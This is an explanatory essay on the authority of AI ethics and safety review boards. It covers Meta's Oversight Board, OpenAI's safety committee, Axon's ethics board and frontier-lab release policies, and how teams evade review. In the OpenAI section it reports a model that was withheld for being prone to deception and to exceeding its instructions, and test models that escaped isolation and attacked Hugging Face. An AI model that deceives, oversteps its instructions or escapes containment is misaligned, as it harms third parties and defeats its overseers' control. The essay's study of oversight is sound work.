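A company can write the review board's power into its charter. Changing a charter normally takes a proposal from the directors and a vote of the shareholders, so executives cannot do it alone. The directors can also form a committee and give it some of their own powers. When that committee rejects a launch, the company itself has made the decision, and nobody has to sue for damages. Only directors can sit on such a committee, so the company would have to make an outside ethicist a director first.

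In February 2024, a Delaware court decision cast doubt on agreements that give one shareholder a veto over many of the directors' decisions. The legislature responded that summer by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without someone's approval. An ethics board's veto may therefore be more legally secure if the company promises it to a shareholder.

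### From internal policies to regulators

These are the main devices, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Device | Who could undo it? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Executives | Rewrite the policy or dissolve the board |
| Launch process that needs the board's sign-off | Executives | Change the process or launch by another route |
| Published decisions and overrides | Executives, unless the board has its own right to publish | Stop publishing |
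| Contract with a separate entity | The company and the entity together, or the company alone at a price | Amend the contract, let it expire, or break it and pay |
| Committee of directors | The full board of directors | Vote to dissolve the committee or replace its members |
| Commitment to a regulator | The company and the regulator together | Agree to change or end it |

A company follows an internal policy out of habit and to avoid embarrassment, and it can drop the policy quickly. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google shut down an external advisory council on AI a week after announcing it.

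A launch process is a little stronger because someone has to take a visible step to bypass it. If the hiring tool can't go live until a board member enters an approval code, a manager can't launch it just by ignoring the board's email. Someone has to change the settings, and the system can record who did. But the process helps the board only if the board holds the code. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for new models, but the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

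Publishing the board's decisions and any overrides makes it riskier for a company to ignore the board. Schuett and colleagues mention public outcry, board resignations, employees threatening to leave and shareholder pressure as possible consequences. The risk depends on the company. An AI developer that competes for a small number of researchers has a lot to fear from an angry open letter, while a supermarket chain may find that few shoppers care how it ranks job applicants.

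It is debatable whether a committee of directors binds a company more firmly than a contract does. Executives cannot override a committee by paying damages, because the committee acts with the directors' authority. But the full board of directors can usually dissolve the committee with a single vote, while it cannot cancel a contract on its own. A company that is serious about binding itself can use both.

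If a company commits to a regulator that it will follow the board's decisions, an outside body can take it to court for breaking that commitment. Companies rarely make such commitments unless the regulator has something they want, such as permission for a merger.

Legislators can also make a company's own policy enforceable, though a company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that this policy is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

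### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was the only ethics board in practice that could make binding decisions.

Meta set up two legal entities to separate the board from itself. It funds a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people, and the trust funds a limited liability company. Trustees manage that company and appoint the board's members. The members provide their services to Facebook and Instagram, but their contracts are with the limited liability company, so they don't risk losing a job at Meta if they vote against it.

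The board's funding is also fairly secure in the short run. Its annual budget was $20 million, and Meta funded the trust several years in advance, so the company could not respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting that year's budget. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. A committee of the board selects new members, which makes it hard for Meta to fill the board with people who favor the company.

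But Meta appoints the trustees, and the money will run out if Meta stops paying. Meta could presumably let the board wind down this way without disobeying a ruling, so the structure seems to protect the board's individual decisions better than its long-term survival.

The board's binding power is also narrow, which may be part of why Meta accepted it. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, whereas obeying a veto on a new product could cost a company millions. A board that reviews launches would also need more access than one that reviews posts. Members can read a disputed post themselves, but they can't judge an unreleased product unless the company shows them the product and its test results.

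### How OpenAI's safety committee got its power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began with much less power than it has now. The directors formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left the committee.

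In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it through special shares that let only the nonprofit appoint the company's directors. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan, which allowed both to obtain commitments from the company. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" after reviewing the plan for over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

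The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
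- The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the information that its directors receive.

OpenAI has combined a committee of directors with a contract, a charter provision and a commitment to regulators. The contract is with the nonprofit, which owns part of the company. Without the charter provision, directors who delay a profitable model might worry about being accused of neglecting shareholders' interests.

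### Who could take that power away

On paper, neither OpenAI's executives nor the company's directors acting alone can remove the committee's power. The nonprofit's board is the body most likely to do so. Under the memorandum, it must notify the California attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. However, the memorandum also states that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the attorney general could argue that removing that power would break the agreement. A San Francisco court would settle the dispute.

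Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, but a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it. The nonprofit's board may also give up its special shares. The board must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which would give the attorney general time to go to court but little time to prepare. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

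A more practical weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. If the nonprofit and the company wanted to weaken the contract between them, most of the directors would be approving the change for both sides. Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who serve only on the nonprofit's board.

For most of that year, Kolter was the only such director. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will attend the company's board as a nonvoting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement. Two directors are still a small minority, and the rest of the nonprofit's board can outvote them.

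In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is hard to judge the committee that way because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If OpenAI defines the phrase narrowly, the committee could keep its veto but have few chances to use it.

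The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Without staff, they would depend on the company for most of what they know about a model. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

### What the committee is known to have stopped

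In November 2025, Kolter said that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. Fortune (2025) reported that he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. It had also held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

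This is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but weaker evidence that it could stop one the company badly wanted, since nobody seems to have resisted. Kolter's testimony also leaves out a lot that an outsider would need to judge the committee, such as which models it delayed, for how long, and what changed in the meantime.

OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. It is unclear whether the committee was involved in the decision. The company's own safety staff may have stopped the model before the committee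 had to.

Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The attorneys general have only partly answered that objection. They can go to court if OpenAI takes away the committee's power, but the memorandum does not let them order the committee to use it.

Halting releases also cannot prevent harm that occurs before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it, according to Not For Private Gain. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

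The committee's remit covers both the development and release of models, so it might have been able to intervene if it had known. For a hiring tool that does nothing until recruiters use it, approval before launch is probably early enough. A company that tests software that can break into other people's computers should also have to get its board's approval before it starts a dangerous test.

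## What company and government review bodies have done with their powers

OpenAI's committee is unusual because its chair has testified in court about how often it used its power. Most organisations publish little about what their review boards approve or reject, so researchers have to ask the people who deal with the boards.

### Eight boards that review algorithms

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI at companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits. Eight of them described a board that reviews algorithms at their organisation. Five of these boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and the other three could not.

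| Sector | How does the board decide? | What does it review? | How does it measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | By consensus | Everything, with more scrutiny for riskier systems | Number of overdue findings |
| Finance | By consensus | Everything, with more scrutiny for riskier systems | No public failures |
| Health | By majority vote | Everything | Number of approvals and of issues caught before deployment |
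| Health | By unanimous vote | Documentation | Not yet decided |
| Health | The co-chairs decide | Everything | Numbers of registered tools and reviews, and outcomes of reviews |
| Health | No power to decide | Projects whose developers ask for a review | None given |
| Tech | No power to decide | Documentation | Not yet decided |
| Government | No power to decide | Depends on the risk | None given |

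Nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success, and none gave a clear threshold for it. Most of the measures in the table count activity. The number of approvals, for example, shows how busy a board is. The number of issues caught before deployment is more useful, but a high number could mean the reviewers are thorough or the project teams are careless. A finance company with no public failures may have a good board, or it may have harmed customers who never found out why the company turned them down.

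The supermarket chain's board could improve its records by noting how often people with employment gaps reached the top 20% before and after each change it required to the hiring tool. This would not capture every harm, but it would show whether the board's decisions affected the problem it was worried about.

Four of the five boards with the power to stop projects had at least one way to measure their success, while none of the three boards without it did. Perhaps organisations that give a board this power also want to know what the board achieves. But the two groups differ in other ways. All five boards with power are in finance or health care, which already had strict systems for managing risk. Three of the five include board service in members' jobs, whereas all three boards without power rely on volunteers. If the boards with power do prevent more harm, the cause could be the sector's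 regulators or the members' paid time as much as the power to stop projects.

Six of the 17 interviewees named enforcement as a challenge, especially where the board could not stop a project. Thirteen named the tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that people in their organisations saw this kind of governance as losing money because it slowed development. The delay varies widely. At one finance company, the board approves low-risk systems almost instantly and takes two weeks to a month over complex ones. At one health organisation, full approval can take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

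A board that can't show results may also struggle to survive. One interviewee said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to be fired, because they look unproductive on the usual measures of code and efficiency.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more impactful ways for an organisation to govern its AI. This reasonably summarises the interviewees' views, but nobody measured what happened to the people the algorithms affected. Each board's description comes from one person. The researchers contacted 35 people, including some they found at a conference on fairness in AI, so the interviewees probably cared more about the subject than most people in their jobs. The interviews date from the summer of 2023.

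The 2025 interviews with public-sector staff suggested that boards with real power may still be uncommon. A 2022 survey of more than 850 organisations, cited by Hadley and colleagues, found that 56% relied entirely on a chief data officer or someone in a similar role. One person can decide faster than a board, but several of Hadley's interviewees worried about that person's conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and workload.

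### Binding rulings and recommendations at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded by its own trust, rules on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and these rulings bind Meta. The board also recommends changes to the rules for everyone on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but Meta is free to refuse them, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

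Meta can accept the Oversight Board's decision on a post and refuse its recommendation in the same case. In 2023, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then the prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta took the video down but declined the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

The available figures cover only the recommendations. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board had made more than 300 since January 2021, and Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The board requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, so the figure is not based only on the company's own claims. But it combines finished and unfinished work, so it does not show how many recommendations Meta has fully implemented.

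Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response can be a refusal, so this number is weak evidence of compliance. Meta's appendix to the report gives the status of individual recommendations in the second half of 2025. Of the 73 that concerned policy or enforcement, Meta had completed 13, was working on 47, had classed 12 as long-term and planned no further updates on one. The completed recommendations are 18% of the 73, but this is not Meta's completion rate since 2021, because recommendations it finished in earlier years have presumably dropped off the list.

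Even if Meta obeyed every ruling, the difference between that 100% and the 74% for recommendations would not measure the effect of binding power. Meta can obey a ruling in minutes by restoring or deleting a post, and anyone can check that it has. A recommendation may take engineers months and affect billions of users, and Meta may carry out only part of it. Because the board knows that Meta can refuse a recommendation, it may ask only for changes that Meta is likely to accept, which would raise the 74%, or ask for more than it expects to get, which would lower it.

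A fairer test would compare binding and non-binding requests of similar cost. Meta has no reason to run one, because it would have to let the board impose some expensive changes.

The recommendations may well have done more good than the rulings. In 2024, Meta adopted the board's recommendation to label content that people had created or altered with AI. The labels affect far more posts than any single ruling could, though Meta may have had other reasons to introduce them. Meta also answers the recommendations in public and publishes its progress twice a year, which makes it harder to ignore them quietly. A company that won't give its board a veto could at least publish similar responses and progress reports.

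### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

The external AI council that Google dissolved in 2019 is a poor test of advisory power because it never met, so Google had no advice to follow or reject. Google announced the council's eight members in late March. Thousands of employees objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google ended the council in early April.

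The AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a much longer record. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, and Axon sometimes rejected its advice. But members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

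In June 2022, nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers. The board had earlier voted against a different and much smaller plan, so the company was not overriding a rejection of this one.

Axon first raised the idea of a Taser-equipped drone more than a year before members of its ethics board resigned over the plan, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance, so that an officer would not have to fire a gun. The board worried that police might misuse the drones and use force more often, and that the harm would fall mainly on communities that were already overpoliced. A few weeks before the resignations, it voted 8 to 4 to recommend that Axon not run even a limited pilot.

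The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway. Nine of them write in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had just begun to write a public report on the proposal.

On June 2, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it had begun developing the Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings. It wanted to install them in schools and other public places, along with cameras that would stream live video. The board had never considered this use. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as the board's operating principles required.

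Eight of the twelve members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had been in the minority. This suggests that the new plan bothered even some members who could accept the old one.

If the 8 to 4 vote had been binding, Axon could not have run the police pilot. It could still have announced the school plan, because the vote did not cover schools and Axon did not submit that plan to the board. Axon broke its duty to consult the board, and the only consequences were the resignations and the bad publicity. A binding board would have needed that duty too, as well as a rule that covers public announcements, since Axon had not yet launched a product.

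The resignations had an effect. Smith said that Axon was "pausing work on this project" and that the announcement had been meant to start a conversation, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. But members can resign only once, and they then lose access to the company's plans. In January 2023, the former members published a report calling for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force.

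Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The company calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and The Markup found no public reports or operating principles on its website. In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. The resignations had delayed the Taser drone project, but that September a spokesman said Axon was still exploring the idea and had nothing for sale.

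Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because commercial interests can easily outweigh ethical advice. His experience supports this, although the board had changed several of Axon's products in its first four years. Its advice seems to have worked best before Smith had committed himself publicly.

### Who decides whether to release a model

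The largest AI developers have policies on who approves the release of a dangerous model. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can halt it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leave the decision mainly to people inside each company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The process has four main steps:

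1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
4. They promptly share the decision with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission.

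The directors and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The directors could presumably still step in, because they are in charge of the company, but the policy does not require their approval. It also has no rule for settling disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, which the chief executive would probably win because the officer is a member of staff.

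There is one important exception. The directors and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic thinks AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and the argument that rival models would create much of that risk anyway plays a major role in its decision to go ahead. A second check makes sense here because any company in a race could use the same excuse. But the check depends on how executives explain their decision, since they don't need anyone else's approval if they conclude that a model is safe enough regardless of what rivals do.

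Outside reviewers can criticize Anthropic publicly but cannot block its decisions. The trust can request an external review, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. Anthropic must arrange a review if its models can greatly speed up AI research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by which time executives may already have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the full review finished before the directors and the trust see the report.

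Under the policy, at least 200 employees also receive the complete report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches. Breach reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. These rules may help someone discover that executives have ignored a risk, but they do not let that person block a model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough, when a model reaches a level of capability that could cause severe harm. DeepMind can generally release the model only after the "appropriate" internal governance body finds the case adequate. This resembles binding review, but the company decides which body is appropriate and who sits on it, so outsiders can't tell how willing its members would be to rule against the executives.

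Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff document a model's dangerous capabilities and recommend whether to deploy it. They must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Neither Microsoft's framework nor DeepMind's gives an outside body a veto.

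Microsoft has also bypassed an existing review body. Its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI was supposed to approve new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it, as the company acknowledged in 2024. As at Axon, the product reached the public before the board could reject it, so nobody needed to override a rejection.

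### Who delayed Anthropic's next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

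It is not publicly clear who made this decision. The key passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided" and names no person or body. Nolan's report does not identify the decision-maker either. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide on development plans, so they probably made this decision, perhaps after talking to the directors or the trust.

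In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even if its policy does not require a pause (Anthropic, 2026), so its executives would not have needed permission to do so. They can usually approve a model as well as stop it, whereas university officials can stop a study but cannot approve one that an IRB has rejected.

The delay is evidence that a company's leaders may slow down voluntarily, and nothing public suggests that a review body forced them to. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A case in which a review body wanted a delay and executives expected it to cost a lot of money would be more informative.

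Outsiders also have trouble checking how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Amodei has taken some steps that would be hard to fake, such as moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. They may be able to tell whether the delay is real, but their access does not give them a vote.

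Amodei also announced in his essay a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A board that controls only releases could order such a pause, but it could not control when training starts.

### Waivers in US government agencies

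US federal agencies have a procedure that requires a written explanation when they set aside a safeguard, while company executives may leave none. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies should use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that play a main part in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, keep suitable human oversight and give people a way to contest decisions that harm them. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

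Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks and explain in writing why following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical agency operations. The officer must track the waivers and report them to OMB, and can revoke one at any time.

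The first ground for a waiver concerns people's safety, while the second protects the agency's work. If an agency uses software to spot dangerous faults in aircraft, and switching it off for more testing would leave inspectors with no replacement, a waiver could make people safer. An officer might use the second ground to keep a fraud detector running before staff had finished testing it, because benefit claims would otherwise pile up. The agency would avoid a backlog, but honest claimants would bear the risk of being wrongly flagged.

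The same memorandum makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting the use of AI in their agencies, so the officer is not a neutral judge either. An appeals panel like the one described earlier would have no such duty. But a waiver is narrower than most overrides because it lifts a specific requirement for a specific system, and the officer must record a reason before the agency can rely on it. The supermarket chain could use the same form for its own overrides, adding an expiry date and sending a copy to the board.

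A waiver sets aside a general rule, whereas an override in a company sets aside a board's judgment about one project. The number of waivers would therefore be a poor measure of how often officials ignore expert advice. It also would not show how strictly an agency applies the rules, because an agency that has granted no waivers may be following every practice or may have decided that hardly any of its systems are high-impact.

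## Whether more authority reduces more risk

Blackman's rule of thumb, that a review board with more authority is likely to reduce more risk, holds if nothing else changes. A board with a veto can stop every project the company would have dropped on the board's advice, and some it would have launched anyway. But a veto also gives teams more reason to hide things from the board, and executives more reason to care who sits on it.

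### The best case for a veto

Companies find advice easiest to follow when it costs them little. Suppose the supermarket chain's board objects to two tools, the hiring tool, which would save £200,000 a year, and another that would save £10,000. The chain drops the smaller one and launches the hiring tool. It has followed half of the board's advice but given up less than 5% of the potential savings. If the hiring tool also affects more people, the advice failed in the more important case, whereas a veto would have stopped both tools.

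A veto may also reduce risk before the board meets, because a team that expects the board to reject a careless proposal has a reason to test its software properly or drop a bad idea early. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) compares letting an employee who knows more than the boss decide with keeping a veto over the employee's proposals. In the paper, the veto is better however far apart their preferences are, provided that it leads the employee to drop poor proposals that would otherwise have gone ahead, and that such proposals are common enough.

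The interviews with public-sector staff provide a little evidence of this effect. Some staff cut back their AI projects before going to the units that could veto them. They may have removed the harmful parts, or only the parts that a reviewer was likely to notice.

Deterrence works best when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the examples of cheating on taxes and embezzling company money, where more checking makes people behave better. A company rule against feeding applicants' health records into software would work the same way. But when the chain's team began building the hiring tool, nobody knew that it would rank people with employment gaps so low, and the team was in the best position to find that out.

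### A board that depends on the team for its facts

Aghion and Tirole mainly study this second kind of case. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little will usually approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. An overloaded boss has real authority over only a few of the many decisions they have the right to make.

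In their model, the boss learns the facts about the possible projects with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. The subordinate's favourite project is worth b to the subordinate. The boss's favourite is worth only βb to the subordinate, where β is a number up to 1 that is higher when their interests are closer. If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate can expect

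E · β · b + (1 − E) · e · b

minus the cost of the work. The first term covers the cases in which the boss knows the facts and chooses. The second covers those in which only the subordinate knows them and the boss approves the proposal. A higher E helps the subordinate only if β is greater than e, so a subordinate who is well informed and wants something different from the boss does better by keeping quiet.

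Suppose the chain's board can veto any version of the hiring tool, and so insist on the one it prefers, but gets most of its facts from the team. The team's favourite version is worth £100,000 to the team, and the board's is worth £40,000 to the team. The team has a 90% chance of finding a version that works. The board has a 30% chance of discovering the tool's problems unaided, or 80% if the team shares its failed tests. The team can expect £75,000 if it withholds those tests and £50,000 if it shares them.

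If the board's version were worth £95,000 to the team, sharing would raise the team's expected gain slightly, from £91,500 to £94,000. A board therefore hears least from the teams that would lose the most from its changes, though it most needs to hear from them.

In the model, a team that keeps the final decision always benefits from a better-informed adviser, because the adviser can suggest a project when the team has found none but cannot use what it learns to overrule the team. This advantage can disappear if sharing information takes effort, since a team that needs no help may not bother to brief a board that cannot stop it.

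This creates a trade-off between being obeyed and being informed. Suppose that teams submit 20 harmful projects, and that a board objects to every harmful project it understands. The number it stops depends on both shares:

| | Board understands 30% | Board understands 50% | Board understands 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company follows half of its objections | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Company must follow all of them | 6 | 10 | 16 |

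With these invented numbers, an advisory board that understands 80% of the harmful projects stops more of them than a veto board that understands 30%. The veto board would need to understand more than 40% to stop more than the advisory board.

The board can try to force disclosure. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed boss can do this by refusing to approve any project until the subordinate has ruled out the damaging ones. This works if some of the possible projects would do real damage and the boss can verify what the subordinate discloses. The chain's board could refuse to consider any hiring tool without test results broken down by employment gap, and have its own analyst rerun the test. Withholding the results would then lead to rejection. This seems to me the most useful countermeasure available to a board with a veto, but it works only for questions the board thinks to ask.

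American medical boards have full formal authority to reject a study, but they still leave some questions largely to the researchers. Federal rules expect an IRB to check that a trial has enough scientific merit to justify its risks. According to *Flying Blind*, interviews have consistently found that members do not assess this systematically. Some admit ignoring the duty, and others do not feel qualified.

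### When to leave the decision to the team

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers whether an organisation should delegate a decision to the person who knows the facts instead of asking that person for a report. Someone who expects others to act on a report has a reason to slant it. Delegating avoids this problem, but the decision then reflects that person's preferences. Dessein shows that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with the organisation's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the organisation worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

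A team that builds software to plan its own shifts will suffer from its own mistakes, so a board could reasonably only advise it. The hiring tool's team gains from the launch while strangers bear the harm, and this conflict of interest may be extreme enough to justify a veto. This fits Sandler and Basl's suggestion that the strongest powers may suit only sensitive projects.

Marino's article replies to results like Dessein's, and the disagreement depends largely on whether a veto makes teams drop bad proposals before anyone reviews them. Neither model measures how real review boards behave. Marino and Dessein also both judge an arrangement by how well it serves the organisation, so a company using their models will account for harm to job applicants only if it counts that harm as its own loss.

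### How teams get around a veto

A team can escape a veto by describing its project as something the review rules don't seem to cover. If the chain's rules cover "automated hiring decisions", the team might call its tool a search aid, since a recruiter still makes the phone calls. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India reached the public without the review it was supposed to have, though this doesn't show that anyone was trying to avoid a rejection.

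The countermeasure is to define the board's remit by what software does. The chain could require review of anything that changes the order in which recruiters see applicants, and let the board decide whether a borderline project needs review. Someone must also look for projects that were never submitted, for example by comparing the board's files with the chain's software purchases.

The penalty for skipping review also affects whether teams submit their tools. Suppose review takes six weeks and the chain switches off any tool that skipped it for 26 weeks. A team that cares only about time will submit if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 23% (6 ÷ 26). If the chain instead only sends the tool for the ordinary six-week review, such a team loses no extra time by skipping review, even if it expects to be caught.

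Late submission is a subtler form of avoidance. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate can start work without permission and the boss can stop it later, but only at a high cost. The boss then intervenes only when the expected loss from letting the work continue exceeds that cost. If the chain would have to pay a supplier £80,000 to cancel the hiring tool, a board that weighs the company's costs will let through a tool that does £60,000 of net harm. It would have rejected the same tool before the chain signed the contract.

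Nishi and colleagues point out that at AI conferences, authors have usually collected their data and finished most experiments before a reviewer sees the paper. They propose requiring a short, early ethics submission before authors can submit a full paper. A company could similarly withhold a project's main budget until the board has seen the plan. The board would still need to review the project again before launch, because some disparities appear only in testing.

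### How a veto affects the board and the executives

Board members may hesitate to reject a project when that would end a year of their colleagues' work. A low rejection rate cannot show whether this is happening.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews. But half of the reviews did not compare the proposed study's risks with its benefits, and 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce it. The panels were evidently willing to demand corrections but less consistent in addressing questions that might lead to a rejection, perhaps because those questions are uncomfortable or because a form is easier to correct.

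A board is less likely to hesitate if it also has milder powers, such as approving a tool for only one region or for three months. It can also decide which results would lead to rejection before it sees any. The company could test whether board members would ever reject a project by secretly adding an invented one with a serious flaw to the queue.

Management can keep a board's veto but fill the board with people who will not use it. Executives have less reason to pack an advisory board, since they can ignore it. The nearest evidence comes from American boards that review medical research for a fee and belong to no hospital or university. These independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

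Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to please a client. Four independent boards in GAO's sample took about a week to reach a first review, while three boards attached to institutions took three to eight weeks. The faster reviews are weak evidence of lenience, because independent boards often have paid members and meet every week.

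University boards have conflicts of interest too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions in which 25% of those who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected, although federal rules forbid this.

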